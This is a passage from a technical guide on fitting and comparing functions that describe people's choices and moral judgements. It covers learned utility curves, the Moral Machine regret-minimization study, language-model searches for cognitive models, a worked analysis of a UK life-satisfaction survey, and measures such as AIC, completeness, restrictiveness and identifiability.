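where xᵢ is a payoff, qᵢ is its probability and u is a curve. Instead of assuming a formula for u, they let a small neural network learn its shape. The result favoured the gamble that most people chose in 81.4% of the test problems. Prospect theory also bends the probabilities, replacing qᵢ with w(qᵢ), and with both curves learned it reached 82.3%. A network that could use everything about both gambles in any way reached 84.8%.

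Each step removes an assumption, so the improvement measures how much that assumption reduced predictive accuracy. The largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer. A scoring function can't do this, because it assigns an option the same number whatever the alternative is. An analyst could make the same comparison for moral judgements by fitting one network that scores each outcome separately and another that takes both outcomes as input together. If the second predicts much better, no choice of scoring function would fit the judgements.

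Peterson and colleagues then looked for the problems where the unrestricted network most outperformed the simpler theories. These included pairs in which every payoff of one gamble beat every payoff of the other, and pairs that set a likely loss against high uncertainty. They used these findings to build a "mixture of theories", which blends two utility curves and two probability curves differently depending on the pair. When one gamble is worse in every outcome, the model assigns a fixed probability to choosing it. The model reached 84.2%, close to the unrestricted network's score, and needed less data. People can read its four curves, but neural networks still determine the blend, so the theory is only partly readable.

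A network is unreliable without enough training data. With only as many problems as earlier experiments had, the learned formulas predicted less well than those researchers wrote by hand. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, 2019), an earlier report on this research with over 240,000 judgements, attributes the weak record of standard machine learning in this area to scarce data, which is a problem because human choices are noisy. A survey of a few hundred people about inequality would probably have the same problem.

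### Revising a moral model where the network does better

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, applied a similar method to moral choices. Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a self-driving car should kill when it can't avoid killing someone. The site collected about 40 million decisions, and Agrawal and colleagues used the 15.2 million in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

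Their readable model valued each side by adding up the utilities of its characters, such as a man, a girl, a doctor or a dog. It subtracted a penalty if saving that side meant swerving, and another if its pedestrians were crossing illegally. A logistic response model turned the difference between the two sides' values into a probability of choosing to save one side over the other. The model had 22 adjustable numbers, and the neural network they compared it with had over 3,000.

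The obvious way to improve the readable model is to look at the dilemmas where its predictions are furthest from people's answers, but this can mislead when the data are faulty. In the worst case, the model predicted that 11.5% of people would let the car kill four humans to save a dog and three cats, while 99.4% of 649 people did. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% killed the humans. Agrawal and colleagues treat the 99.4% result as noise. It is too extreme to come from ordinary slips by 649 people, so a recording fault seems more likely. In either case, adding a rule to explain it would have made the model worse.

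The general difficulty is that the gap between answers and a formula has two parts:

average of (answer − formula)² = average of (true rule − formula)² + noise

When there are many questions, the largest gaps between the formula's predictions and people's answers will often be the ones with the most noise. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the formula with the network's predictions instead. This is better once the network's errors are smaller than the noise in the answers. For example, if 70% of people favour an option and 50 of them answer, the observed share will typically be off by about 6 percentage points, so a network that is typically off by 3 points is more accurate. With 1,000 people per question, the observed share is typically off by only about 1.4 points, so it is better to compare the formula with the answers.

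The largest gaps between the formula and the network involved a human crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal crossing legally on the other side. In one such dilemma, the formula predicted that 70% of people would kill the human, while the network predicted 27% and the actual figure was 30%. The formula's prediction was too high because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference in value between a human and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favours humans over animals and rules for five other contrasts, such as young against old. They then repeated the comparison three times, adding more contrasts and then combinations of rules.

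| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Utilities only | 71.9% |
| With penalties for swerving and illegal crossing | 75.6% |
| With six contrasts | 76.0% |
| With further contrasts | 76.4% |
| With combinations of two rules | 76.4% |
| With combinations of three rules | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The revisions raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. There wasn't much more to gain, because even predicting the most common answer to each dilemma was right only 80.4% of the time, and that figure is an overestimate because it was calculated from the same answers it predicts. The network mainly helped the researchers decide where to look. The data allow over 11,000 combinations of three features, and the comparison with the network showed which kinds of dilemma to examine. The researchers still had to work out what those dilemmas had in common.

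A rule found this way could be an accident of the data, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of their findings in new experiments with about 2,000 people. The first was that people favour humans over animals less strongly when the human is a criminal. When the choice was between a human and a dog, participants saved a criminal from the car less often than another human in all 18 comparisons, by 11% to 28%. The second was that people excuse children for crossing illegally, but less so if an adult is with them, and 10 of 12 predictions about this held. The third was that when there is no crossing signal, people treat a pedestrian they value less almost as if that person were crossing illegally, and all eight predictions about this held.

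The method can correct a formula only within the form the researchers chose, here a sum passed through a logistic curve. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that this form may be wrong.

### Language models that write the candidates

Researchers now also use language models to propose candidates. The language model reads a description of the task and writes a function as computer code. Ordinary software fits the function's adjustable numbers to people's answers and scores how well it predicts. The language model then uses the best candidates so far to write new ones. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, GeCCo.

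*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) adds two checks to this loop in a system called DisCo. Kwon and colleagues tested DisCo on planning, learning and memory, so the results are not evidence about moral values. In the planning task, 548 people made two choices in a row to reach a reward. In the learning task, 386 people had to find which of three options gave the most reward while the best option kept changing. In the memory task, 1,358 people judged whether they had seen a word before. Each run produced 200 candidates, and the researchers tested the best one on participants whose answers the search hadn't used.

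They scored the functions with the Bayesian information criterion, which combines the loss with a penalty for each adjustable number. Lower scores are better. These are the averages over five runs:

| Task | Established model | DisCo, starting from that model | DisCo, starting from a minimal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 255.2 | 221.3 | 240.5 |
| Learning | 76.1 | 74.5 | 70.6 |
| Memory | 61.8 | 56.0 | 52.0 |

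Starting from an established theory helped the search for planning, but hindered it for learning and memory. An analyst who starts a search from the sum of utilities should therefore also run it from a simpler function.

In the established model of the learning task, people learn at different speeds from good and bad results. In DisCo's best function, they learn at the same speed from both, but gradually forget the value of options they haven't chosen recently. This implies that the longer someone has ignored an option, the longer they will take to return to it, which a new experiment could test.

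DisCo's *Validator* rejects functions that couldn't describe a real decision. It checks that a function always gives the same prediction for the same inputs, and that the prediction doesn't use the answer it is supposed to predict or anything that happened later. Without the Validator, up to 17.8% of the accepted candidates in the planning task gave varying predictions and up to 2.5% used the answer. Removing both checks improved the average score from 221 to 158 (lower is better) when the search started from a simpler established model, but Kwon and colleagues attribute such scores to rule-breaking and overfitting.

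They found similar faults in GeCCo. Its final function was valid in three of five runs on each task, while DisCo's was valid in all five. Some of the invalid functions used the participant's answer, and others calculated the loss incorrectly, for example by using probabilities that didn't add up to 1. GeCCo lets the language model rewrite the code that calculates the loss, whereas DisCo keeps that code fixed. Anyone using a language model to search for value functions should also keep the loss code fixed.

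The *Cleaner* looks for redundant numbers. If a function multiplies the minimum by a and then by b, only the product of a and b affects the predictions, so one number would do. The Cleaner flags adjustable numbers whose fitted values are strongly correlated across people, or hardly vary between them, and prompts the language model for a simpler function. It keeps the simpler version if the score is about as good. When the functions describe moral values, a number that hardly varies can still matter. If everyone gives the worse-off person the same extra weight, the Cleaner will flag that weight, though it may be the most important finding. The analyst should keep it as a constant, set to the shared value, rather than remove it.

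A language model can also explain people's choices in words. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained one on the larger set of gambles to write out its reasoning and then predict what share of people would choose each option, rewarding it for getting close to the real share. Its average squared error on new problems was 0.0148, compared with 0.0113 for the mixture of theories and 0.0204 for prospect theory with learned curves. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human choices with artificial ones that maximised expected value, the written reasoning changed to match. But the explanation is harder to test than a formula, because a reader can't calculate a prediction from written reasoning.

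### How a search can fail

A search can stop at a *local optimum*, where every small change increases the loss but a distant function fits better. Pardeshi and colleagues give an example with six equally weighted people and two comparisons. Only values of p above 6 predict both answers correctly, but gradient descent on p can stop between 3 and 4. A grid search avoids this only if its range is wide enough, and the grid in their main experiment ended at 3.5.

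Searches over code have more of these traps, because a tiny edit can break a function that was nearly right, as Jagadish and colleagues point out. To reduce this problem, DisCo develops several separate groups of candidates and occasionally copies the best ones between groups. Running the whole search several times also helps. If the runs end with clearly different losses, at least some of them have stopped too early.

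A wrong formula can fit a respondent's answers by luck. If the respondent answers ten questions with two options each, and the formula has an even chance of matching each answer, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten. Of the 160,000 three-operation formulas in the small grammar described earlier, about 156 would match all ten by luck. With 20 questions, the expected number falls to 0.15. A formula's length doesn't show how many others the search tried first, so the analyst should report both.

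Luck also affects the choice from a short list of functions if the analyst fits them to each person separately. *To each their own theory* (2023) reports such a comparison for choices between gambles, in which almost every theory fitted some group of people best. People may really differ that much, but if several theories predict someone's answers almost equally well, a few mistaken answers can decide which one fits best.

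Finally, a language model may propose only the kinds of function that were common in its training text. Xie and colleagues compared ways of dividing the work between a language model and a symbolic regression program, using 74 physics equations and seven more complex ones from several sciences. Language models that wrote the equations themselves did almost perfectly on some familiar forms but failed badly on unusual ones, such as a formula for bacterial growth. Letting a language model choose which of the program's equations to keep gave unstable results. The best arrangement overall was for the language model to suggest the inputs, operations and maximum length, while the program built the equations and a fixed numerical rule decided which to keep.

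This bias could be especially misleading for moral values, because so much text discusses the sum, the minimum and a few other well-known theories. A language model would probably propose those first and might never try rank weights of 8, 2, 5 and 1, which can explain why the French participants accepted some transfers and rejected others. Giving the inputs neutral names, such as x and y instead of "utility of the worse-off person", makes it harder for the model to rely on a familiar theory.

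To check for all three failures, the analyst can invent an unusual rule, use it to simulate answers to the real questions, add realistic mistakes, and run the search on those answers. If the search returns a function with a higher total of loss and penalty than the invented rule, it has missed a better candidate. If it returns a different function with a lower total, the search worked, and the analyst needs more answers, better questions or a different penalty.

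## Comparing fits, with a worked example

Once a search has found the best version of each candidate, the analyst must judge whether the differences in fit are meaningful. A recent British survey is a good worked example because its main result is a list of seven numbers.

Layard and Oparina wanted to know how much more people value an improvement for someone who is dissatisfied with life than for someone who is satisfied. In August 2025 the polling company YouGov put their questions to a representative sample of 2,068 UK adults. Respondents rated their own life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and read a summary of how the UK population answers the same question. They then used a dial from 0 to 100 to rate the importance of raising someone's life satisfaction by one point from each level between 3 and 9. As a reference, Layard and Oparina fixed the step from 2 to 3 at 100. They didn't start lower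 because only about 1% of people in the UK report a level below 2.

The median answers were 83, 80, 72, 69, 60, 50 and 49. Going from 9 to 10 therefore counts about half as much as going from 2 to 3.

Layard and Oparina summarised the answers with the isoelastic function, under which an extra unit for someone at level U is worth U^(−α), up to a constant factor. Taking logarithms gives a straight line whose slope is −α:

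ln(importance) = constant − α·ln U

They estimated the slope from all the individual answers and found an α of 0.48, with a standard error of 0.013. This is close to 0.5, which would mean adding up the square roots of everyone's life satisfaction.

### Three curves through seven medians

The isoelastic form was the only one that Layard and Oparina fitted, so their estimate doesn't show whether another function would describe the answers better. The fits below are new calculations from the published medians, not results from the study. Each curve has two adjustable numbers:

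- Power: 158.3 × U^(−0.515)
- Exponential: 115.8 × e^(−0.0965U)
- Straight line: 103.4 − 6.21U

| Starting level | Median answer | Power | Exponential | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83 | 89.9 | 86.7 | 84.8 |
| 4 | 80 | 77.5 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| 5 | 72 | 69.1 | 71.5 | 72.4 |
| 6 | 69 | 62.9 | 64.9 | 66.1 |
| 7 | 60 | 58.1 | 58.9 | 59.9 |
| 8 | 50 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 53.7 |
| 9 | 49 | 51.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 |
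| Root-mean-square error | | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

Under the power curve, which is the isoelastic function, importance falls by a constant 30% each time the starting level doubles, as scale invariance requires. Under the exponential, importance falls by a constant percentage, about 9%, with each extra level, as translation invariance requires. The straight line falls by 6.2 points per level and satisfies neither axiom.

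The isoelastic form comes last. It is too high at level 3, too low from 4 to 7, and too high again at 8 and 9, because a power curve drops steeply at first and then flattens out, while the medians fall at a fairly steady rate. Layard and Oparina examined the errors of their function and judged the fit adequate, though they noted that it might give slightly too much weight to people at the top of the scale. They were looking at individual answers, which probably vary too much for a six-point miss in the middle to stand out.

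The comparison is slightly unfair to the power curve and the exponential, because the table measures errors in points, while these two fits minimise errors in the logarithm of the answers. Only the line was fitted to minimise errors in points. In logs, a miss of 5 points counts for more at 50, where it is 10% of the answer, than at 83, where it is 6%. Refitting the two curves in points lowers the error to about 4.1 for the power curve and 2.5 for the exponential, and changes the power curve's exponent from −0.515 to about −0.47. The three fits still rank in the same order, and they also do if we measure errors in logs, where the typical miss is about 6% for the power curve, 4% for the exponential and 3.5% for the line.

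Even so, we can't tell from seven medians which curve is right. The exponential and the line never differ by more than two points between levels 3 and 9. People tend to answer in round numbers, which can easily move a median by that much. The medians also come from the same respondents, so they aren't independent evidence, and a median can follow a curve that few individuals follow. The curves differ more below level 2, but the survey had no questions there.

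The result also depends on whether we force the curves through the fixed value of 100 at level 2. The fits above don't use that value, and there the power curve gives 111, the exponential 95 and the line 91. If we force every curve through 100, the exponential fits best, with an error of 3.3, while the power curve and the line have nearly equal errors of 4.4 and 4.5.

Both approaches are defensible. Respondents were told to treat the first step as worth 100, so a function that describes their values should arguably give it that score. But they didn't choose that number, and the dial stopped at 100, so someone who thought the step from 3 to 4 was just as important could only err by scoring it too low. This may partly explain why the fall from 100 to 83 is the largest in the series.

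### How the analysis moves α

Even if we accept the isoelastic form, the estimate of α depends on how the analyst handles the answers. The first two columns below come from Layard and Oparina. The third gives the importance that each α implies for the step from 9 to 10, with the step from 2 to 3 set at 100.

| Analysis | α | Step from 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.48 | 49 |
| Including the fixed value of 100 | 0.39 | 56 |
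| Keeping answers of zero | 0.42 | 53 |
| Mean regression | 0.62 | 39 |
| Respondents to whom the question made no sense | −0.10 | 116 |
| Respondents to whom it made complete sense | 0.61 | 40 |
| The same respondents, with mean regression | 0.98 | 23 |

The standard error of 0.013 implies a range of roughly 0.45 to 0.51, and every alternative in the table falls outside it. A standard error measures how much the estimate would vary between samples if the analysis stayed the same, so it doesn't include the effect of changing the analysis.

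Including the fixed value flattens the power curve and lowers α, because 100 is below the level the curve would otherwise reach at 2. The main analysis drops 353 zeros, out of roughly 14,500 answers, because zero has no logarithm. Keeping them lowered α. A zero for the step from 9 to 10 expresses a strongly egalitarian view and might be expected to raise α, so the decrease suggests that many zeros were at lower levels and may have been mistakes.

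The main estimate uses median regression, which minimises the total size of the errors. Mean regression minimises the sum of their squares, so people who give very little importance to the higher levels pull its estimate further towards a high α. Layard and Oparina prefer the median partly because it fits the idea that the median voter's view should decide.

The exponent in the fit to the medians also depends on where we place each step on the scale. The main analysis places the step from 3 to 4 at level 3. Placing each step at its midpoint instead, so that this one is at 3.5, changes the exponent from −0.515 to −0.57. The exponential and the line fit exactly as well as before.

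The biggest difference is between people who understood the question and people who didn't. About 21% said it made no sense at all, and 27% said it made complete sense. The confused group's α is close to zero because many of them rated every step alike, so including them probably makes the public look less averse to inequality than it is, as Layard and Oparina point out. But leaving them out would change who the sample represents, because people with degrees found the question clearer. An alternative is to keep everyone and use a response model in which some respondents ignore the starting level. That model should also allow for the dial's cap at 100.

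### New people and new questions

The usual way to test a function on held-out data is *cross-validation*. The analyst splits the data into, say, ten parts, fits the function to nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been used for testing once.

Holding out a tenth of the British respondents tests whether the results hold for new people, but it gives little evidence about which curve is right. The held-out respondents' median answers will be almost the same as everyone else's, so all three curves will do about as well as before, and a list of the seven medians will do as well as any of them.

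The curves do worse when we hold out questions. If we predict each median from the other six, the typical error is 7.7 points for the power curve, 3.8 for the exponential and 3.0 for the line. Most of the power curve's error comes from level 3, where it predicts 100 and the actual median is 83. We can't test the list of medians this way, because it contains no prediction for a level that it leaves out.

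A stronger test would ask respondents to choose between two policies. Layard and Oparina illustrate their weights by comparing a policy that moves 1,000 people from 2 to 3 with one that moves 1,500 people from 8 to 9. The weights favour the first policy, by 100,000 to 75,000. An analyst could put this choice to respondents and vary the number of people the second policy helps. The power curve predicts that respondents switch to the second policy when it helps about 2,040 people. The exponential predicts a switch at 1,780 and the line at 1,690. If the second policy helped 1,900 people, the power curve would therefore predict that respondents choose the first policy, while the exponential and the line would predict that they choose the second.

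None of the three curves would fit the answers to the gambles that Cooper and colleagues used, which are yet another kind of question. Those answers imply a much steeper fall in importance than the ratings do. Layard and Oparina report other ways of combining the gamble answers that narrow the gap, but it remains far larger than the differences between the curves.

Research on attitudes to risk also suggests that new questions are a harder test than new people. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) predicted *certainty equivalents*, the sure amounts that people consider as good as a gamble. They fitted economic formulas and flexible machine-learning methods to some groups of people and tested them on others. They divided each method's error on a new group by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted to that group, so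 a score of 1 is about as good as possible.

Within a single group, the flexible methods usually predicted slightly better. Between groups, the middle 90% of scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. But when Andrews and colleagues used only groups that had faced the same gambles, all the methods had nearly identical ranges. So the flexible methods predicted well for new people, and their large errors came mainly from unfamiliar gambles.

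An analyst can also look for questions that a function will get wrong. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes Liang's earlier work with Drew Fudenberg on a simple model of how people play a game for the first time. The model predicted play in existing experiments very well. Liang and Fudenberg trained an algorithm to predict where the model would fail, used the algorithm to choose new games, and had people play them. The model did badly on these games, although people's choices still followed a consistent pattern. Its earlier success had depended partly on which games researchers happened to use.

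### Penalties for extra numbers

If there is too little data to hold any out, analysts often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), with which Kwon and colleagues scored DisCo's functions, or the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

AIC = 2k − 2·ln L

BIC = k·ln n − 2·ln L

k is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of observations, and L is the probability of the observed answers under the best-fitting version of the function. Lower scores are better. AIC estimates how well the function would predict new data of the same kind. Comparing BIC scores approximates comparing how probable the candidates are given the data, if they start out equally likely and one of them is true.

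If errors are independent and normally distributed, −2·ln L is n times the logarithm of the average squared error, plus a constant. We can use this to score the three curves, in the versions fitted in points. All three have the same number of parameters, so the penalty doesn't affect the comparison. The exponential scores about 2.8 worse than the line, and the power curve about 9.5 worse than the line. The medians are therefore about 4 times as probable under the best line as under the best exponential, and over 100 times as probable as under the best power curve. The seven errors aren't independent, though, so these figures overstate the evidence.

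The penalty matters when one function has more adjustable numbers than another. A plain sum of utilities rates every step the same and has one fewer adjustable number than the line. Its AIC is still 23 points worse, because it misses the whole decline. Adding a squared term lets the line bend, but reduces the total squared error only from 29.6 to 27.9. That reduction is too small to offset the penalty for the extra number, so the curve scores worse than the straight line on both criteria.

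With seven observations, each extra parameter adds a penalty of about 2 under either AIC or BIC. With all 14,500 individual answers, the penalty is still 2 under AIC but 9.6 under BIC. It is unclear what n should be when each person answers seven related questions. Counting people lowers the BIC penalty to 7.6.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Even the right function will mispredict some choices, because people answer inconsistently. If someone answers mistakenly one time in ten, the right function predicts about 90% of her choices, so a function that predicts 89% has little room to improve.

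We can estimate this ceiling for ratings by repeating questions, just as we estimate the slip rate for choices. Suppose a respondent's two ratings of the same step typically differ by 14 points. If her errors are independent, each rating has a typical error of 14/√2, or about 10 points, and no function of the outcomes can reliably predict her ratings with a smaller error.

*Completeness* measures how far a function has got towards the ceiling:

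completeness = (baseline error − function's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

The baseline is a deliberately simple prediction. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues applied the measure to 8,906 certainty equivalents that 179 Swiss students gave for 50 gambles. Their baseline was each gamble's expected value. To estimate the lowest achievable error, they used a lookup table, which predicts each answer from the average of other answers for the same gamble.

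| Prediction | Average squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory's error is close to the lookup table's, though it looks large on its own. No formula that uses only the prizes and probabilities could do much better on these gambles. To improve the predictions, researchers would need new inputs, such as a person's answers to other questions. A different formula with the same inputs, however, removes most of expected utility's avoidable error.

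A raw error rate can also mislead when some games are easier to predict than others. One model picked the wrong action 49% of the time in one set of games and 44% in another, but it was about equally complete in both, at 68% and 67%. Its error rate was lower in the second set because those games were easier to predict, and the lookup table's error rate was lower there too, at 34% compared with 41%.

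This kind of ceiling includes disagreement between people as well as each person's inconsistency, because the lookup table gives everyone the same prediction. An analyst who fits a separate function to each person needs a ceiling for each person, and so has to ask each person the same questions more than once. A lookup table also needs many answers to each question. If every respondent sees different outcomes, the analyst can instead use a flexible method such as a neural network, but its error may be above the true minimum.

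If we take a constant rating as the baseline and zero as the lowest achievable error, the power curve is 89% complete for the British medians, the exponential 96% and the line 97%.

### What else the function could have fitted

High completeness is weak evidence for a function if the function would have fitted almost any answers. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang measure this flexibility with *restrictiveness* in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020). The analyst generates many sets of random answers, fits the function to each, and divides the function's error by the baseline's. The average of these ratios is the function's restrictiveness. It is 0 if the function can fit any set of answers exactly, and 1 if it never does better than the baseline.

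The random answers have to obey some basic conditions, or the function would get credit for ruling out nonsensical answers. Fudenberg and colleagues required that each gamble's certainty equivalent lie between its two prizes and that better gambles get higher values. They then tested several versions of prospect theory on 25 gambles with no losses. The full version has one parameter for how the value of money curves and two for how people distort probabilities.

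| Adjustable numbers | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Value of money and both probability numbers | 95% | 0.29 |
| Both probability numbers | 91% | 0.49 |
| Value of money and one probability number | 84% | 0.43 |
| Value of money only | 18% | 0.81 |

With only three adjustable numbers, the full version removes 71% of the baseline's error on random answers. It removes 95% on real answers, which is better but much less impressive than it first seemed. The version in the second row does better than the one in the third on both measures, although both have two adjustable numbers. AIC and BIC give them the same penalty because they count adjustable numbers, not the range of answers those numbers allow.

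We can do a similar calculation for the British medians. Suppose we draw many lists of seven random numbers between 0 and 100 and sort each list from highest to lowest. Across these lists, the squared error of the best straight line is about 8% of the squared error of a constant. A line is therefore about 92% complete on random falling answers, compared with 97% on the real medians, so most of its success comes from the answers falling at all. Wierenga found the same problem with van Praag's income surveys.

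How restrictive the line looks depends heavily on the choice of random answers. If we leave the seven numbers unsorted, the line's error is 83% of the constant's, which makes the same line look very restrictive. The relevant figure depends on what the analyst already believed. Someone who already assumed that people would give priority to the less satisfied should use the sorted lists.

Restrictiveness isn't valuable for its own sake. As Liang points out, if we knew the true function, we could consider that function alone, and it would be fully complete and as restrictive as possible. We accept some flexibility because we don't know the function, or because it may differ between groups. An extra parameter is worth adding if it raises completeness a lot and lowers restrictiveness only a little.

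These measures still score a theory using the parameter values that best fit the data. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, proposes using values that the theory's supporters already consider plausible. She draws these at random from earlier research and scores the resulting predictions without fitting them to the new data. In an application to certainty equivalents for gambles, expected utility kept 85% of its fitted completeness and prospect theory 66%. Disappointment aversion kept only 3%, so nearly all of its apparent success came from fitting.

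The isoelastic function shows why this matters. The values of α that people's choices about income transfers usually imply, 0.1 to 0.5, would have predicted an importance of between 86 and 47 for the step from 9 to 10. The median answer was 49. Comparisons of whole societies usually imply an α of 1 to 3, which would have predicted between 22 and 1. The fitted curve looks equally good whichever view someone held beforehand, but only one of them would have come close. (Income and life satisfaction are different things, so neither view was firmly committed to these predictions.)

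Bayesian statisticians also score a theory before fitting it, by averaging the probabilities that its plausible versions give to the data. Einsiedler's method penalizes vague theories more, because a version that predicts well can't make up for one that predicts badly. Suppose a theory has two equally plausible versions, which give the observed answers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.0001. The average is 0.2, half what the better version would score alone. Averaging the logarithms instead, as Einsiedler's method in effect does when errors are normally distributed, gives the equivalent of a probability of 0.006.

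### Can the procedure find the right answer?

Analysts can use simulated answers to test a comparison, not only a search. In *model recovery*, the analyst treats each candidate in turn as the true rule, simulates answers from it, and counts how often it wins the comparison on those answers.

For the seven medians, we can estimate how often the better-fitting function is the true one with a simple approximation instead of a simulation. Suppose each median has an independent error of about 2.4 points, as the line's misses suggest. If either the exponential or the line is true, the better fit identifies the true one only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Between the power curve and the line, it does so about 95% of the time. On these assumptions, the line's better fit is meaningful evidence for it over the power curve but very little evidence for it over the exponential. Halving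 the errors would raise the 70% to nearly 90%.

A proper test would simulate individual respondents instead of medians. They would have slightly different curves and round their answers, the dial would stop at 100, and about a fifth of the respondents would rate every step the same. Any of these could distort the medians. If simulated people who all use power curves often produce medians that a line fits best, then the line's better fit in the real survey is no evidence against the isoelastic function.

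Model recovery can also help choose between criteria. A power mean includes the plain sum as the case p = 1, so its best fit is always at least as good as the sum's. An analyst who compares only the raw loss will therefore almost never conclude that people add up utilities, even if they do. With plenty of data from people who use the sum, AIC wrongly selects the power mean about 16% of the time. BIC does so about 1% of the time with 1,000 answers, but its larger penalty makes it more likely to miss a real but weak aversion to inequality. The analyst should simulate both cases with the planned questions and sample size before collecting answers, while the questions can still be changed.

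## When several functions fit the same answers

The exponential and the straight line fit the British medians about equally well, and a better search wouldn't change that. Ties like this have three possible causes: the analyst has too few answers, the questions never vary the relevant features independently, or the tied functions predict the same answers to every question of that kind.

A shortage of answers is the easiest problem to fix. If one candidate correctly predicts that a respondent will pick the equal outcome 60% of the time and another predicts 50%, ten answers typically favour the first by only 1.2 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 takes about 150 answers.

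More answers can't separate the weights of two features that always change together, as happiness and freedom did in the earlier example. Suppose the score is a × happiness + b × freedom, and in every question the happier outcome is also freer by the same amount. The answers then depend only on a + b, so weights of 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 3 and −1 all predict the same answers. A question in which happiness rises and freedom falls can separate them. If the correlation between the features is 0.99, the analyst can separate the weights with the existing questions, but needs about 50 times as many answers as with uncorrelated features.

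If a respondent always picks the outcome with the higher score, her choices can't distinguish the minimum from twice the minimum, whichever questions the analyst asks. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) call this ambiguity *representational* and distinguish it from *experimental* ambiguity, which new situations can remove. For example, they treat rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 as the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, only in different units. They study agents whose actions reveal a reward function, but the distinction also applies to surveys.

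An analyst can find the cause of a tie by treating one of the tied functions as the true rule and simulating a very large number of answers to the existing questions. If the tie breaks, the real survey had too few answers. If it doesn't, the analyst simulates answers to new questions that vary every feature at random. If the tie still holds, the functions are probably equivalent for that kind of data.

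### What each kind of answer can reveal

An *equivalence class* is a set of scoring functions that predict exactly the same answers to every question of a given kind. Unlimited data can at best identify the class that contains the true function. The class depends on the kind of answer and on the response model:

| Answers | Changes to the scores that no answer can detect | What the answers reveal |
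|---|---|---|
| Choices between certain outcomes, with no slips | Any increasing transformation | The order of the outcomes |
| The same, with a fixed slip rate below one half | Any increasing transformation | The order of the outcomes |
| Logistic choices, with β known | Adding a constant | The order and the size of every gap |
| Logistic choices, with β unknown | Adding a constant or changing the unit | The order and the relative sizes of the gaps |
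| Choices among gambles, under expected utility | Adding a constant or changing the unit | The order and the relative sizes of the gaps |

The case of logistic choices with a known β has a short proof. If P is the probability of choosing A over B, the logistic formula rearranges to

f(A) − f(B) = ln(P/(1 − P))/β

Suppose another function, g, predicts the same probability for every pair. Then f(A) − f(B) = g(A) − g(B), so f(A) − g(A) = f(B) − g(B). This holds for every pair, so g is f plus a constant. If β is unknown, the probabilities determine only β times each difference in score, so the analyst could double every score and halve β without changing any prediction.

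For gambles, the analyst finds the probability q at which an outcome X is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability q and the worst outcome otherwise. Under expected utility, X's score is then a fraction q of the way from the worst score to the best. Once the analyst chooses those two scores, all the others are fixed.

A respondent's slips can reveal the gaps between her scores. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a version of this result for sequences of actions, but warn that it depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. For example, if a respondent has a fixed slip rate, as in the table, and slips one time in ten however far apart the two outcomes are, her slips reveal nothing about the gaps. Even with logistic noise, large gaps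 are hard to measure because slips become rare. With β = 1, a gap of 6.9 produces one slip in 1,000 choices and a gap of 9.2 produces one in 10,000.

Restricting the hypothesis space can settle some of what the answers leave open. The square of a power mean ranks outcomes as the power mean does, but no two power means with different p rank all outcomes in the same order. An analyst who considers only power means can therefore find p from error-free choices. Similarly, if the score is a sum φ(u₁) + φ(u₂) + … over people, the order of the outcomes is enough to fix φ up to its zero point and unit. When one person's gain exactly offsets another's loss, the two changes in φ must be equal in size. That inference is only as reliable as the assumption that the score is a sum.

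### When ambiguity does no harm

An analyst doesn't always need to know which function in a class is the true one. Skalse and colleagues compare what the data leave open with what the task requires. Write D(f) for all the answers that f would produce and T(f) for the result of using f in the task. The ambiguity is harmless if, for any f and g under consideration,

D(f) = D(g) implies T(f) = T(g)

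Error-free choices are enough to rank outcomes that are certain, because every function in the class gives the same ranking. Choosing between risky policies also requires data on choices among gambles. Scores of 0, 4 and 9 put the outcomes in the same order as their square roots do, but the two sets of scores lead to different choices about the gamble in the introduction.

Adding up several people's scoring functions requires still more. Suppose Ann's function scores two policies 0 and 1, and Ben's scores them 1 and 0. The totals are equal, but if Ann's units were half as large, her scores would be 0 and 2 and the second policy would win. Ann would choose the same gambles either way. Amin and Singh call differences of unit superficial. That is true when predicting what one agent will do, but the unit decides the result when an analyst adds different agents' scores. If the total includes everyone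 who ever lives, the zero point also matters, because it determines whether an additional person raises or lowers the total.

Skalse and colleagues also show that ambiguity can be harmless in one setting and serious in another. Suppose a survey asks about a job-training scheme that respondents believe has an even chance of success, and their answers give the scheme as a whole a score of 5. Success and failure might score 6 and 4, 10 and 0, or 30 and −20, since each pair averages 5. For a new scheme with only a 10% chance of success, these pairs give scores of 4.2, 1 and −15, and other pairs that average 5 could give any number. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for rewards that depend on where an action leads. A survey analyst can avoid this problem by asking about success and failure separately.

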